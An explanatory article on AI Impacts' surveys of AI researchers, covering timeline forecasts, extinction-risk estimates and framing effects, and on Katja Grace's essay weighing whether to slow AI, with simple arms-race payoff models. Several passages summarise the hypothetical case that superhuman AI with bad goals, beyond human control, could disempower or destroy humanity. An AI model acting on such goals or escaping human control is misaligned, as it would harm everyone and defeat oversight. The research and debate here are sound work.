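# AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers and Katja Grace's case for slowing AI

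## AI Impacts and how it publishes research and opinion

AI Impacts is a small research group in Berkeley, California, that studies how and when advanced artificial intelligence might arrive and what would follow. Its best-known work is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a repeated poll of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Katja Grace, the group's co-founder and lead researcher, led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace urged people who fear the technology to consider holding it back. Her advocacy raises the question of whether readers can trust the group to measure expert opinion on AI.

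AI Impacts publishes both descriptive research and policy arguments. Descriptive research, such as a poll of experts, reports what is so, or what people believe, without recommending action. A policy argument is a case for or against a course of action, such as slowing AI development. AI Impacts also publishes a good deal of work in between, where a named writer argues about what is true and leaves readers to decide what to do about it.

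### Origins and purpose

Grace and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, founded the project in 2014, according to AI Impacts' wiki. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, soon became involved. MIRI announced in *An improved “AI Impacts” website* (2015) that it had used a targeted donation to move the site to a sturdier platform and improve the content. At the time, Grace was a part-time researcher at MIRI, and Christiano often collaborated with the institute.

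AI Impacts still says it is based at MIRI. Grace, an insider, told the hosts of Hear This Idea's podcast episode *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds Up* that the project was at MIRI but "pretty separate". Donations, at least, go through MIRI, and donors who send a check make it payable to MIRI, with "For AI Impacts" on the memo line.

AI Impacts has always been small. In a March recruiting post, Grace (2022) counted two full-time people and recalled a summer with as many as seven. By October 2023 the group's wiki listed four full-time staff: Rick Korzekwa, Zach Stein-Perlman, Harlan Stewart and Jeffrey Heninger. All four are now among the 18 past contributors on its About page, which lists Grace as the only researcher and two other people in support roles. With only one researcher left, the organization's views have become harder to separate from Grace's.

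Grace (2015), in *The AI Impacts Blog*, gave two premises for the project. The first is that the details of how human-level AI arrives matter, because having seven years to prepare is very different from having seventy. The second is that existing data can improve people's guesses about those details. The intended readers are AI researchers, philanthropists who fund them and policy-makers. So the founders wanted the research to inform decisions from the beginning, though they left open what those decisions should be.

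The staff break a big question into smaller ones until they reach one they can answer. To learn whether AI progress will jump suddenly, they ask whether technologies in general do, and then whether Eli Whitney's cotton gin was much better than the gins just before it. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Daniel Filan (2021) asked how the group chooses its questions. Grace said that staff listed projects in a big spreadsheet, scored them by how useful they expected each one to be and how well equipped they were to do it, and then debated the ones they disagreed about. She preferred projects that add an empirical fact. A reader with a very different outlook can still use a fact about cotton gins, but an author's overall opinion is useful only as far as the reader trusts the author.

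Grace also acknowledged to Filan that surveys have rhetorical uses. People often want to say that some claim about AI "isn't a crazy idea", and it helps to point to a poll of many machine learning researchers instead of a blogger's list of several. A poll can be used this way and still be accurate, but Grace saw, well before writing the slowdown essay, that the findings could help one side of an argument.

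In the 2022 recruiting post, Grace divided work on AI risk into "understanding the situation" and intervening. Grace guessed that ten to a hundred times as much labor went into intervening, and concluded that one more person would probably do more good working on understanding. Grace compared understanding to science and strategy to engineering, and worried that would-be strategists skip the science, for example by asking how bad it would be for a rival to win an AI arms race before checking whether an arms race is the right description.

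That post's starting point was hardly neutral. Grace called AI risk a "top-notch cause area", and "cause area" is a term from effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources. Several funders in that movement support work on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Some of them have funded AI Impacts. Yet Grace thought the research would be useful even if AI turned out to be fairly safe, because showing this "could redirect mountains of valuable effort to real problems".

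An essay about intervening followed nine months later. It is compatible with the recruiting post, because that post was about where an additional worker should go, and Grace said in it that achieving anything generally takes intervention as well.

### Telling a finding from an opinion

The site's three main parts are a wiki, a set of reports and a blog. Wiki pages usually carry no byline. Staff and a small set of colleagues edit them, and AI Impacts wants them to document what people know so far, offer a reasonable view, and change in response to disagreements. A typical page opens with its conclusion, followed by the support. For example, the page on geoengineering, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), begins with the estimate that spraying aerosols into the stratosphere could stop or reverse global warming at a direct cost of $1–10 billion a year.

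Some reports are signed, such as Tom Adamczewski's on how to analyze the survey's forecasts, which AI Impacts (2024) published that December. Blog posts generally carry a name and a date, and the blog has included opinion from the start. In 2015 Grace promised it would offer "speculative opinions" alongside the best findings, and in 2022 she described it as the place for "more opinionated takes".

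Some contributors have been careful to separate research pages from blog posts. Daniel Kokotajlo began *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020) as a research project, decided that a "fun speculative brainstorm" worked better as a blog post, and explained this at the top. The copyright terms also differ, as AI Impacts waives its rights in research pages but keeps them in blog posts.

Still, format is only a rough guide to whether a piece is research or opinion, because survey findings appear on the blog too. Grace published an illustrated summary of the 2023 survey there, as well as the FAQ on methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the same survey. It has nine authors, four of them from outside AI Impacts, while the slowdown essay has only one.

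A page's wording is often a better guide than its location on the site to whether it is research or opinion. The slowdown essay's wording shows that it is an argument, whatever the site's menu calls it. The essay is in the first person throughout. Grace writes about "my corner of the world" and says she has no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow some AI research, though she thinks the first-pass guess should be "probably".

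AI Impacts appears to have no written policy on advocacy or on whose views a post expresses. None turned up on its About page, on its blog or in its guidance for wiki editors. The nearest thing is the recruiting post of March 2022, which Grace introduced as a personal post, "not some kind of officialesque missive from the organization". In it she says that staff focus on questions whose answers they are unsure of, try to write neutrally, and are unlikely to look for the best way to "convince people of AI risk".

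The post is an awkward place for a commitment to neutrality because, by its own terms, it does not represent the group's views. The commitment is also narrow, since it covers persuading people that a risk exists but not persuading them how to respond, which is what the slowdown essay tries to do.

The slowdown essay opens with no such label. AI Impacts published it on its own site under the line "Katja Grace, 22 December 2022", and its blog still lists the essay among its most popular posts, alongside the summary of the 2023 survey. The essay also ran on World Spirit Sock Puppet, the personal site where Grace mainly blogs, and on the forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The byline gives no reason to read the essay as an official position, but it would be unfair to describe it as something Grace did outside AI Impacts.

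### Signed and argumentative work

Less than four months before the date on the slowdown essay, Grace wrote a long list of objections to the case for worrying about AI. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) first sets out the argument for existential risk ("x-risk"), which is that superhuman AI systems, if people build them, will probably be goal-directed, that their goals will probably be bad by human standards, and that they would be powerful enough for bad goals to end in disaster. Grace then looks for weaknesses in each step. AI Impacts (2022) described the result as "sixteen weaknesses in the classic argument".

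Grace went through several of them on Hear This Idea. A system that reliably books appointments is goal-directed enough to be worth paying for, but it need not maximize anything, and the usual catastrophe scenarios rely on something like a maximizer. Businesses may not want maximizers anyway, since employers generally prefer staff who keep to their role.

Grace was most hopeful about the second step. An older argument held that a small error in writing down human values would ruin the outcome. If the description left out boredom, for example, the future might consist of one pleasant thing repeated forever. Grace answered that current systems learn from examples, and that a system trained on faces does not omit the nose. Systems might learn values as accurately, Grace suggested. Some readers objected that a picture optimized to be as face-like as possible stops looking like a face. Grace was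 somewhat confused by the objection, but could not see why anyone would use the maximized version.

The post recommends nothing, and Grace still worried about AI after publishing it. It does give readers some reason to trust Grace, because a slowdown makes most sense if the risk is real, and an advocate who only wanted to win people over would have had little reason to publish sixteen doubts about that. Grace gives a more practical motive, which is that the post was partly groundwork for neutral wiki pages, with the "more spicy and interesting bits" going on the blog to attract feedback. Grace had still not finished the wiki pages when the podcast was recorded.

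Grace and Nathan Young returned to the subject in August 2024 with "Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk". Each entry has a summary, selected counterarguments, the names of people who have discussed the argument favorably and a link to a wiki page. One argument is that people who broadly agree about good outcomes in today's world might, with much more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic, and that AI may give some people that power. The listed counterargument is that this applies to anything that empowers humans, so it fails to single out AI. Grace is among those named as having discussed this argument favorably. The post describes a debate and includes polls on which arguments readers find most compelling, but its selection of arguments leans toward alarm, much as the 2022 list leans the other way.

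The research closest to the slowdown essay concerns valuable technologies that people chose not to pursue. Grace claimed in the essay that such restraint is common, citing examples such as nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning and geoengineering. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects roughly similar cases, in which people could have expected to gain from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Heninger investigated three cases. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked research on geoengineering. Regulation and public hostility have held back nuclear power. Ethical norms and review boards kept researchers from running human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, in time to speed up the covid vaccines.

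Korzekwa (2023) concluded in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that social norms can strongly restrain a technology, especially when enforceable regulation backs them, and that individual scientists have unusual influence early on. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. Korzekwa cautioned that the writing was "somewhat more confident than my beliefs" and that Heninger might not agree with all of it. It is also unclear how tempted anyone was, because nobody could say how much of the value any single actor would have captured. AI differs from the technologies studied because it already has a large field of people with careers invested in it, and because a single powerful system might endanger the whole world.

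This work's main claims are descriptive, though Korzekwa also makes judgments, such as calling public support for current nuclear safety rules "gravely mistaken". *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, the wiki's list of cases, contains only instances of restraint, so as evidence for the essay it can show that restraint happens but not how often it fails. The unsigned wiki table also has fewer caveats than Korzekwa's text. It puts the value forgone on geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year without noting, beside the figure, Korzekwa's doubt about who could have collected it.

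Heninger, like Grace, has also made recommendations. In May 2024, Heninger's post on the AI Impacts blog, "Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism", advised other movements to avoid becoming as partisan as the environmental movement. Heninger based the advice on a historical study published in separate posts on the previous two days, so readers can accept the history without accepting the advice.

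Korzekwa's *A policy guaranteed to increase AI timelines* (2023) is a joke that also takes the form of a recommendation. It proposes redefining the second as 919,263,177 cycles of radiation from a cesium atom instead of 9,192,631,770. Each year would then be a tenth as long, so ten times as many would pass before powerful AI arrived. Only the post's date, April 1, and its content show that it is a joke, so someone skimming the site's list of recent posts could easily mistake it for a serious call to delay AI.

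## The Expert Surveys on Progress in AI

AI Impacts has published results from three of the survey's four rounds: 2016, 2022 and 2023. Nearly all the questions have stayed the same, so readers can compare the rounds. The 2023 round is by far the largest of the three and added a question about whether AI progress should speed up or slow down.

### Who takes the survey

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, to take its survey. In 2022 it invited a random half of the previous year's authors. For 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and invited everyone whose address it could find. Because it selects people by where they have published, AI Impacts doesn't have to decide who counts as an expert. But these researchers are experts in building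 AI, and Grace and colleagues warn that they aren't known to be skilled at forecasting.

In 2023 the team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Emails to 1,607 of these addresses bounced or failed, and 2,778 people, or 15% of the remaining 18,459, responded. In 2022, 738 people took part, about 17% of those contacted. AI Impacts reports that the 2016 response rate was somewhat higher than the 2023 rate. Of the 2023 respondents, 95% finished the survey, compared with 73% in 2022.

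The team first offered $50, or an equal donation to charity, to 5% of the 2023 list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. Most invitees got an announcement, an invitation on October 15 and four reminders before the survey closed on October 24.

The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It did not mention risk, because mentioning it might attract worried researchers and put off the rest. That would cause non-response bias, which occurs when people who skip a survey differ in opinion from those who answer. Grace and colleagues found no sign of non-response bias large enough to change the results much.

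The survey contains far more questions than anyone would answer in 15 minutes, so each person gets a random selection. Most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. For example, each person made forecasts for four of 39 tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Random assignment also lets AI Impacts test how wording affects answers. If two random groups get different versions of a question and give very different answers, the wording is almost certainly the reason.

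### Two dates for human-level AI

The survey has two questions about when machines will be able to do all human work. One is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which every occupation is fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human ...". For both questions, respondents are instructed to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption, so a job counts as automatable even if people are still doing it.

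These are the years in which the combined forecasts reached a 10% and a 50% chance:

| Round | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

(The journal version of the 2023 paper gives 2136, not 2138, for the last figure in the 2016 row.)

The 50% date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT. The FAOL date moved 48 years earlier. Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. The dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds shifted by an average of one year, and 11 of them moved later. Of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds than in 2016, even though the 2023 date for HLMI was earlier.

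The HLMI and FAOL dates for 2023 are 69 years apart, and the gap exceeded 60 years in every round. This is hard to explain because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. If the two definitions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Besides the difference in definitions, only the HLMI version tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who got the FAOL version first had to forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some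 may also have had physical work in mind, or have been guessing when employers would adopt the machines, despite being instructed not to.

Another framing effect is easier to identify because both versions of the question concern the same event. Half of respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half said how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. AI Impacts does not know which version is more accurate, so its 2047 forecast gives them equal weight. Even 34 years is less than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast, so the shift since 2022 does not depend on the wording.

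The survey also provided an indirect estimate of the date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and Grace and colleagues projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This is some reason to take the HLMI date more seriously, although the projection concerns single areas of AI and doesn't account for any acceleration.

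### How the answers become a date

A headline date such as 2047 is the year in which the respondents' mean probability reaches 50%. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to those points to estimate that person's probability for every other year. It then averages all the respondents' probabilities for each year.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tested both steps on the 2023 data. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can match any two of a person's points but usually not all three. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data. But curves that pass through all three points gave almost the same combined forecast, perhaps because most of the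 original fits were acceptable.

The method of averaging matters much more. For the years 2080 and 2100, answers about FAOL form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. A mean gives weight to both clusters, so a confident minority raises it in the early years and a skeptical minority keeps it lower for centuries. A median reflects the middle respondent's answer and climbs more steeply. Averaging the years themselves would be meaningless because AI Impacts records "never" as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL is therefore about 784,000 years, while the median answer is 70.

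Adamczewski's preferred version pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight and takes medians. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The original method reaches 80% in 2110 for HLMI and in 2843 for FAOL. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and only moderate confidence in the pooling, so 2073 should not be treated as a correction of 2047. Still, reasonable analysts can move the headline date by decades using the same answers.

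The disagreement among respondents is even larger. In the pooled version, the middle half put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported an HLMI or FAOL forecast. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is small, but reporting only HLMI makes researchers seem to expect full automation much sooner than the whole survey suggests.

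### The chance of a very bad outcome

Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey answered two questions about catastrophe. One of the questions had three versions, and each person saw only one version. In all three, respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause was "future AI advances" in the first version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the second. The third version was the same as the first, with "within the next 100 years" added.

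Everyone received the separate question, which was to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
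| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The version about losing control got the highest estimates, even though losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, and a narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but this looks like another framing effect. The questions have also drawn objections. One participant complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that they specify no mechanism.

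The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, the median is 5%, but the mean is 16.2% because the one high answer pulls it up and nobody can answer below zero to balance it. The survey answers are skewed in a similar way, and one respondent in ten put at least 25% on an extremely bad outcome of HLMI. The median therefore represents the typical researcher's level of worry better than the mean does, but it doesn't show that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a probability of at least 10%.

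Most respondents (68%) nonetheless thought good outcomes of HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, while 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. More than half of respondents (55%) attributed concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

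Researchers' alarm does not appear to have grown steadily across the three rounds. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in each round. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, although the expected date of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. The median for extremely good outcomes also fell, from 20% in 2016 to 10% in both later rounds.

### Whether AI should go faster or slower

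AI Impacts first asked the question closest to policy in 2023, ten months after Grace's slowdown essay. It asked respondents what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Grace and colleagues report that 4.8% chose much slower progress, 29.9% somewhat slower, 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% somewhat faster and 15.6% much faster.

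About 35% therefore wanted slower progress and 38% wanted faster. Neither slower progress, which Grace favors, nor faster progress had majority support, so both advocates and opponents of slowing down could accurately cite the results against the other side.

The 35% who preferred slower progress had not endorsed any particular policy. The question assumes that all projects change speed together, which removes the standard objection that careful developers would fall behind careless ones if they slowed down. A respondent could prefer slower progress on that assumption and still oppose every practical plan to achieve it.

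Researchers agreed much more about safety research, which the survey defined as work aimed mainly at minimizing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. In 2023, 70% said that society should prioritize it more or much more than it did, up from 68% in 2022 and 49% in 2016. The definition was broad enough that people with quite different worries could support it. Its examples included making algorithms easier for people to interpret, policy research on the public benefits of AI, and research on long-term existential risks.

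Respondents gave weaker support to work on one specific problem, which the survey took from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A majority (54%) called this very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

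### What has happened since 2023

The forecasts record what researchers believed in October 2023, and on mathematics they have already turned out far too late. Respondents thought it would take 27 years, until 2050, to reach an even chance that AI could solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. On September 8, 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

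Respondents gave AI an even chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, by 2045. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model mostly worked from a single prompt per problem. These results don't quite meet the survey's milestone, which also requires the AI to come up with the theorems, but they are far ahead of the forecast.

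Both tasks were among the six, out of 39, that respondents expected to take more than ten years. The misses are a good reason to distrust the survey's late dates in mathematics. They are weaker evidence against the 17-year estimate for installing the electrical wiring in a new house, and HLMI requires machines to do every task, including that one.

A newer round could show how researchers have reacted, but AI Impacts does not appear to have published one, so the latest available answers are more than three years old. In July 2025, Grace wrote in a forum thread started by AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts again promised them "soon" in its FAQ that October, which was still the newest post on its blog in January 2026. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk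 Before and After a Public Event*, still used the 2023 round as their benchmark for expert opinion.

Other groups have polled researchers in the meantime. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a larger survey that asked over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The centre concluded that existential risk was not what concerned most of them. The two surveys' results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86% thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

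*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on November 7 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Three years of rapid progress could well have caused a large shift in opinion since 2023, when 35% wanted slower progress, but the two figures do not measure the same thing. The 2023 question was about AI progress in general, and a researcher who is happy with that might still want to hold back the few most advanced systems. The 2023 survey also offered no option to stop, though this matters less because anyone who wanted a halt could choose "much slower". The surveys may also have reached different researchers. AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach at six venues, and a survey that recruited respondents differently could get a different answer even if nobody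 had changed their mind.

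## Katja Grace's case for slowing down AI

Grace wrote the slowdown essay for people who already fear that AI might destroy humanity, and asked them only to consider trying to slow it down. Most people she knew had dismissed the idea without much thought. She favored slowing AI only tentatively, and spent most of the essay arguing against reasons for not considering it. Showing that an objection is weak is easier than showing that a slowdown would work, so the essay can rebut the objections without settling what anyone should do.

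Grace uses "slowing" to mean any of three things. AI progress in general could slow, for example if funding fell. People and money could move from riskier work to other work, for example away from very large models. Or researchers could halt a category of work until they were confident it was safe, which for some systems might mean forever. Her similarly broad list of tactics includes refusing to work on AI, publishing less and restricting the supply of computing power. An early commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that these are quite different activities and that many of them were already happening. Grace had already partly granted this, but she found nobody who was working to slow AI now and calling it that.

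Grace believes most strongly that people in AI safety apply a double standard. They had spent well over a decade trying to design a safe superhuman AI, and met each difficulty with more effort, but they took difficulty as a reason to give up on slowing AI down. Grace doubts that slowing AI is much harder than building a machine that could take over the world, making it safe, and doing so before anyone builds a dangerous one. The comparison is fair as far as it goes, but a failed research program mostly wastes time, while a failed campaign against AI companies could leave them less willing to listen.

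### Restraint, coordination and delay

Grace disputes the common assumption that someone will build any technology that is valuable enough. She argues that economic forces are weaker than people think, and cites her list of examples of restraint. According to the essay, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists organized a moratorium on early recombinant DNA research, then guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. Progress can be slow even when nobody is restraining it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

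Grace presents the genetic modification of humans as something that would make a country more competitive, but that countries barely pursue, even without an explicit agreement. The example holds up fairly well. Someone in China went to prison for using CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, on babies, so the norm has force in the country that Americans most often name as the rival who won't hold back. But the norm didn't prevent the experiment. The world can tolerate one breach that affects a few children, but perhaps it can't tolerate one that produces a dangerous superhuman AI. A country that edited embryos would also wait decades for more capable adults, while an AI company can sell a better model almost at once.

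The list also shows only that restraint is common, not that it is wise. If the strep A figures are right, that ban may have been a terrible mistake. Grace calls some of the caution "probably-excessive".

Grace thinks people also picture coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that every country must sign and then resist breaking. Without any treaty, nearly everyone avoids eating sand because they know it is bad for them, and avoids wearing Victorian clothes in the street because it would be odd. If advanced AI would probably kill the people who build it, spreading accurate information might be enough to stop most of them, and similar local laws could stop many of the others. The sand comparison depends on AI being that dangerous to its builders, and it does not fit a builder who expects to get rich and thinks doom is unlikely.

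A slowdown might gain only a couple of years, but Grace thinks that could be very valuable. One extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of that has to go to something useful. Relations between countries change, and public opinion can change very quickly, as it did about covid in February 2020. People may also use one extra year to gain another.

### When racing makes sense

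Grace uses three small games to examine the standard objection that careless developers would overtake careful ones. In each game, two players decide whether to build, and a player who builds loses 1 unit by doing so. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. In the "suicide race", if either player builds, everything is destroyed and both lose 10 units. In the mixed game, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and otherwise the arms race payoffs apply.

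| Game | Neither builds | One builds (builder, other) | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0, 0 | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |
| Suicide race | 0, 0 | −11, −10 | −11, −11 |
| Mixed, 50% doom | 0, 0 | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

In the arms race, each player does better by building, regardless of what the other does, but both would be better off if neither built. In the suicide race, nobody has a reason to build. In the mixed game, the best move is to match the other player. If the other builds, building gives −6 instead of −10, and if the other abstains, abstaining gives 0 instead of −1.

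The same arithmetic works for any probability of doom, *p*. A player who builds alone expects −1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 9 − 20*p*, which is above zero only if *p* is below 45%. If the other player is building anyway, joining in gives −1 − 10*p*. Staying out gives −10 whether or not the world survives, so joining is better if *p* is below 90%. Building is therefore better below 45% whatever the other player does, doing the same as the other player is best between 45% and 90%, and abstaining is better above 90% whatever the other player does.

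These thresholds come from payoffs that Grace invented for illustration, and the lower one is sensitive to them. As she points out, human extinction is not really just ten times as bad as the cost of building powerful AI. If each player lost 100 units from extinction instead of 10, a lone builder's expected payoff would be 9 − 110*p*, and the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%. The upper threshold would stay at 90%, because once a rival builds, the chance of extinction in this model is the same whether or not the other player also builds.

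In reality, a second builder could well raise the danger by making everyone hurry. The games also leave out safety research and give two players a single yes-or-no choice. Their most important simplification may be that both players agree about *p*. If one developer puts the chance of doom at 60% and a rival puts it at 5%, then under Grace's payoffs the rival will build regardless, and the worried developer should build too. Grace accepts that holding back may make no sense against an opponent who is mistaken and racing anyway, and suggests talking to them.

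Grace also made spreadsheet models in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts no effort into safety, and a player who puts everything into it has no chance of finishing first. In the model, the player still does best by putting everything into safety, because half of that work carries over to the rival, and a safer AI in the rival's hands is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. The main benefit would disappear if the rival ignored the safety research. Grace says that the models "probably aren't very good" and that the answer is sensitive to many of the inputs. She claims only that racing isn't obviously right, and the models give good reason to doubt that it is.

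### How Grace uses the survey

If holding back only makes sense when rivals can be persuaded, it matters how worried they already are. Grace says convincing people "doesn't seem that hard". She cites the survey, in which the median researcher seemed to give AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, and her own experience of discussing AI risk with Uber drivers, a therapist and a makeup artist at Sephora.

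The survey shows that most researchers took the risk at least somewhat seriously. But the respondents had been publishing AI research themselves, so it doesn't show that believing in the risk changes what people do. Grace sees this as an opportunity, because people who are already convinced may only need help organizing.

Grace also uses the figure to argue that pushing for caution is cooperative with "many if not most" AI researchers, who presumably don't want to destroy the world. "Many" is right, but "most" is hard to reconcile with the later 2023 survey, in which only a minority wanted slower progress.

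Grace's best use of the survey is to ask how any responsible person can be confident that AI is safe if the typical researcher sees a 5–10% chance of extinction. Even if the researchers were all poor forecasters, their disagreement would still be a reason for someone who feels sure to be less confident.

Grace adds that about half of the surveyed researchers were more pessimistic than she was, so her own estimate must have been near the median. But a 5–10% chance of doom is far below 45%, which makes AI an ordinary arms race under the essay's payoffs. To argue for holding back at those odds, one has to either count extinction as a much larger loss, as in the calculation above, or hope for an agreement, which would leave both players better off even in an arms race.

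Grace (2023) took the argument to a general audience that May in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, an article in Time magazine. Near the top, after the sentence "Experts are scared", she reports the survey's finding that nearly half of more than 550 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would have an extremely bad outcome. She then mentions the statement on extinction risk that hundreds of scientists and the heads of leading AI companies had signed the day before, and argues against racing.

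The figure is accurate, but it sounds more alarming than the median of 5%, and "scared" goes beyond what the question measured.

The article uses the survey only to support the claim that AI is dangerous. Its case against racing rests on an analogy in which a crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because someone else might sprint less carefully. Grace also argues that the players' interests differ from the public's, a point the essay's games leave out. Whether Meta beats Microsoft matters a great deal to their investors and researchers but may hardly matter to anyone else.

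### Objections and replies

Grace wrote the essay partly in answer to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had collected objections to slowing AI. In her summary, a slowdown would mostly affect the United States and the more careful companies, worldwide coordination is extremely difficult, and campaigning would turn friends in the AI companies into opponents. Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected that a push for regulation would fail and leave AI researchers seeing safety advocates as enemies. Alexander may have been less opposed than this suggests. A wiki page on *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* reproduces a later note in which he was "not sure" that Grace really disagreed with him.

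Grace responds to the worry that people who call for caution would lose friends. She objects to describing such calls as "defection", which makes them sound like a betrayal, and would rather people said that AI companies might punish them for speaking out. This is fair, but the punishment would do the same damage whatever people called it. A better reply is that many people outside the AI safety community also have a stake in the outcome and can campaign without losing those friendships.

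Grace argues that if Chinese competition is all that keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and found that dealing with the hundred or so who replied was much like dealing with Americans. This is some evidence that researchers there are reachable, but weak evidence about their governments.

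Another worry is that regulators don't understand AI and would write bad rules. Grace answers that bad rules slow things down all the time, usually by accident. Her answer holds if the aim is to slow AI progress in general, but it is weaker if the aim is to move effort from dangerous projects to safer ones. Regulators would then have to tell the two apart, and a clumsy rule could burden safety research as much as other AI work.

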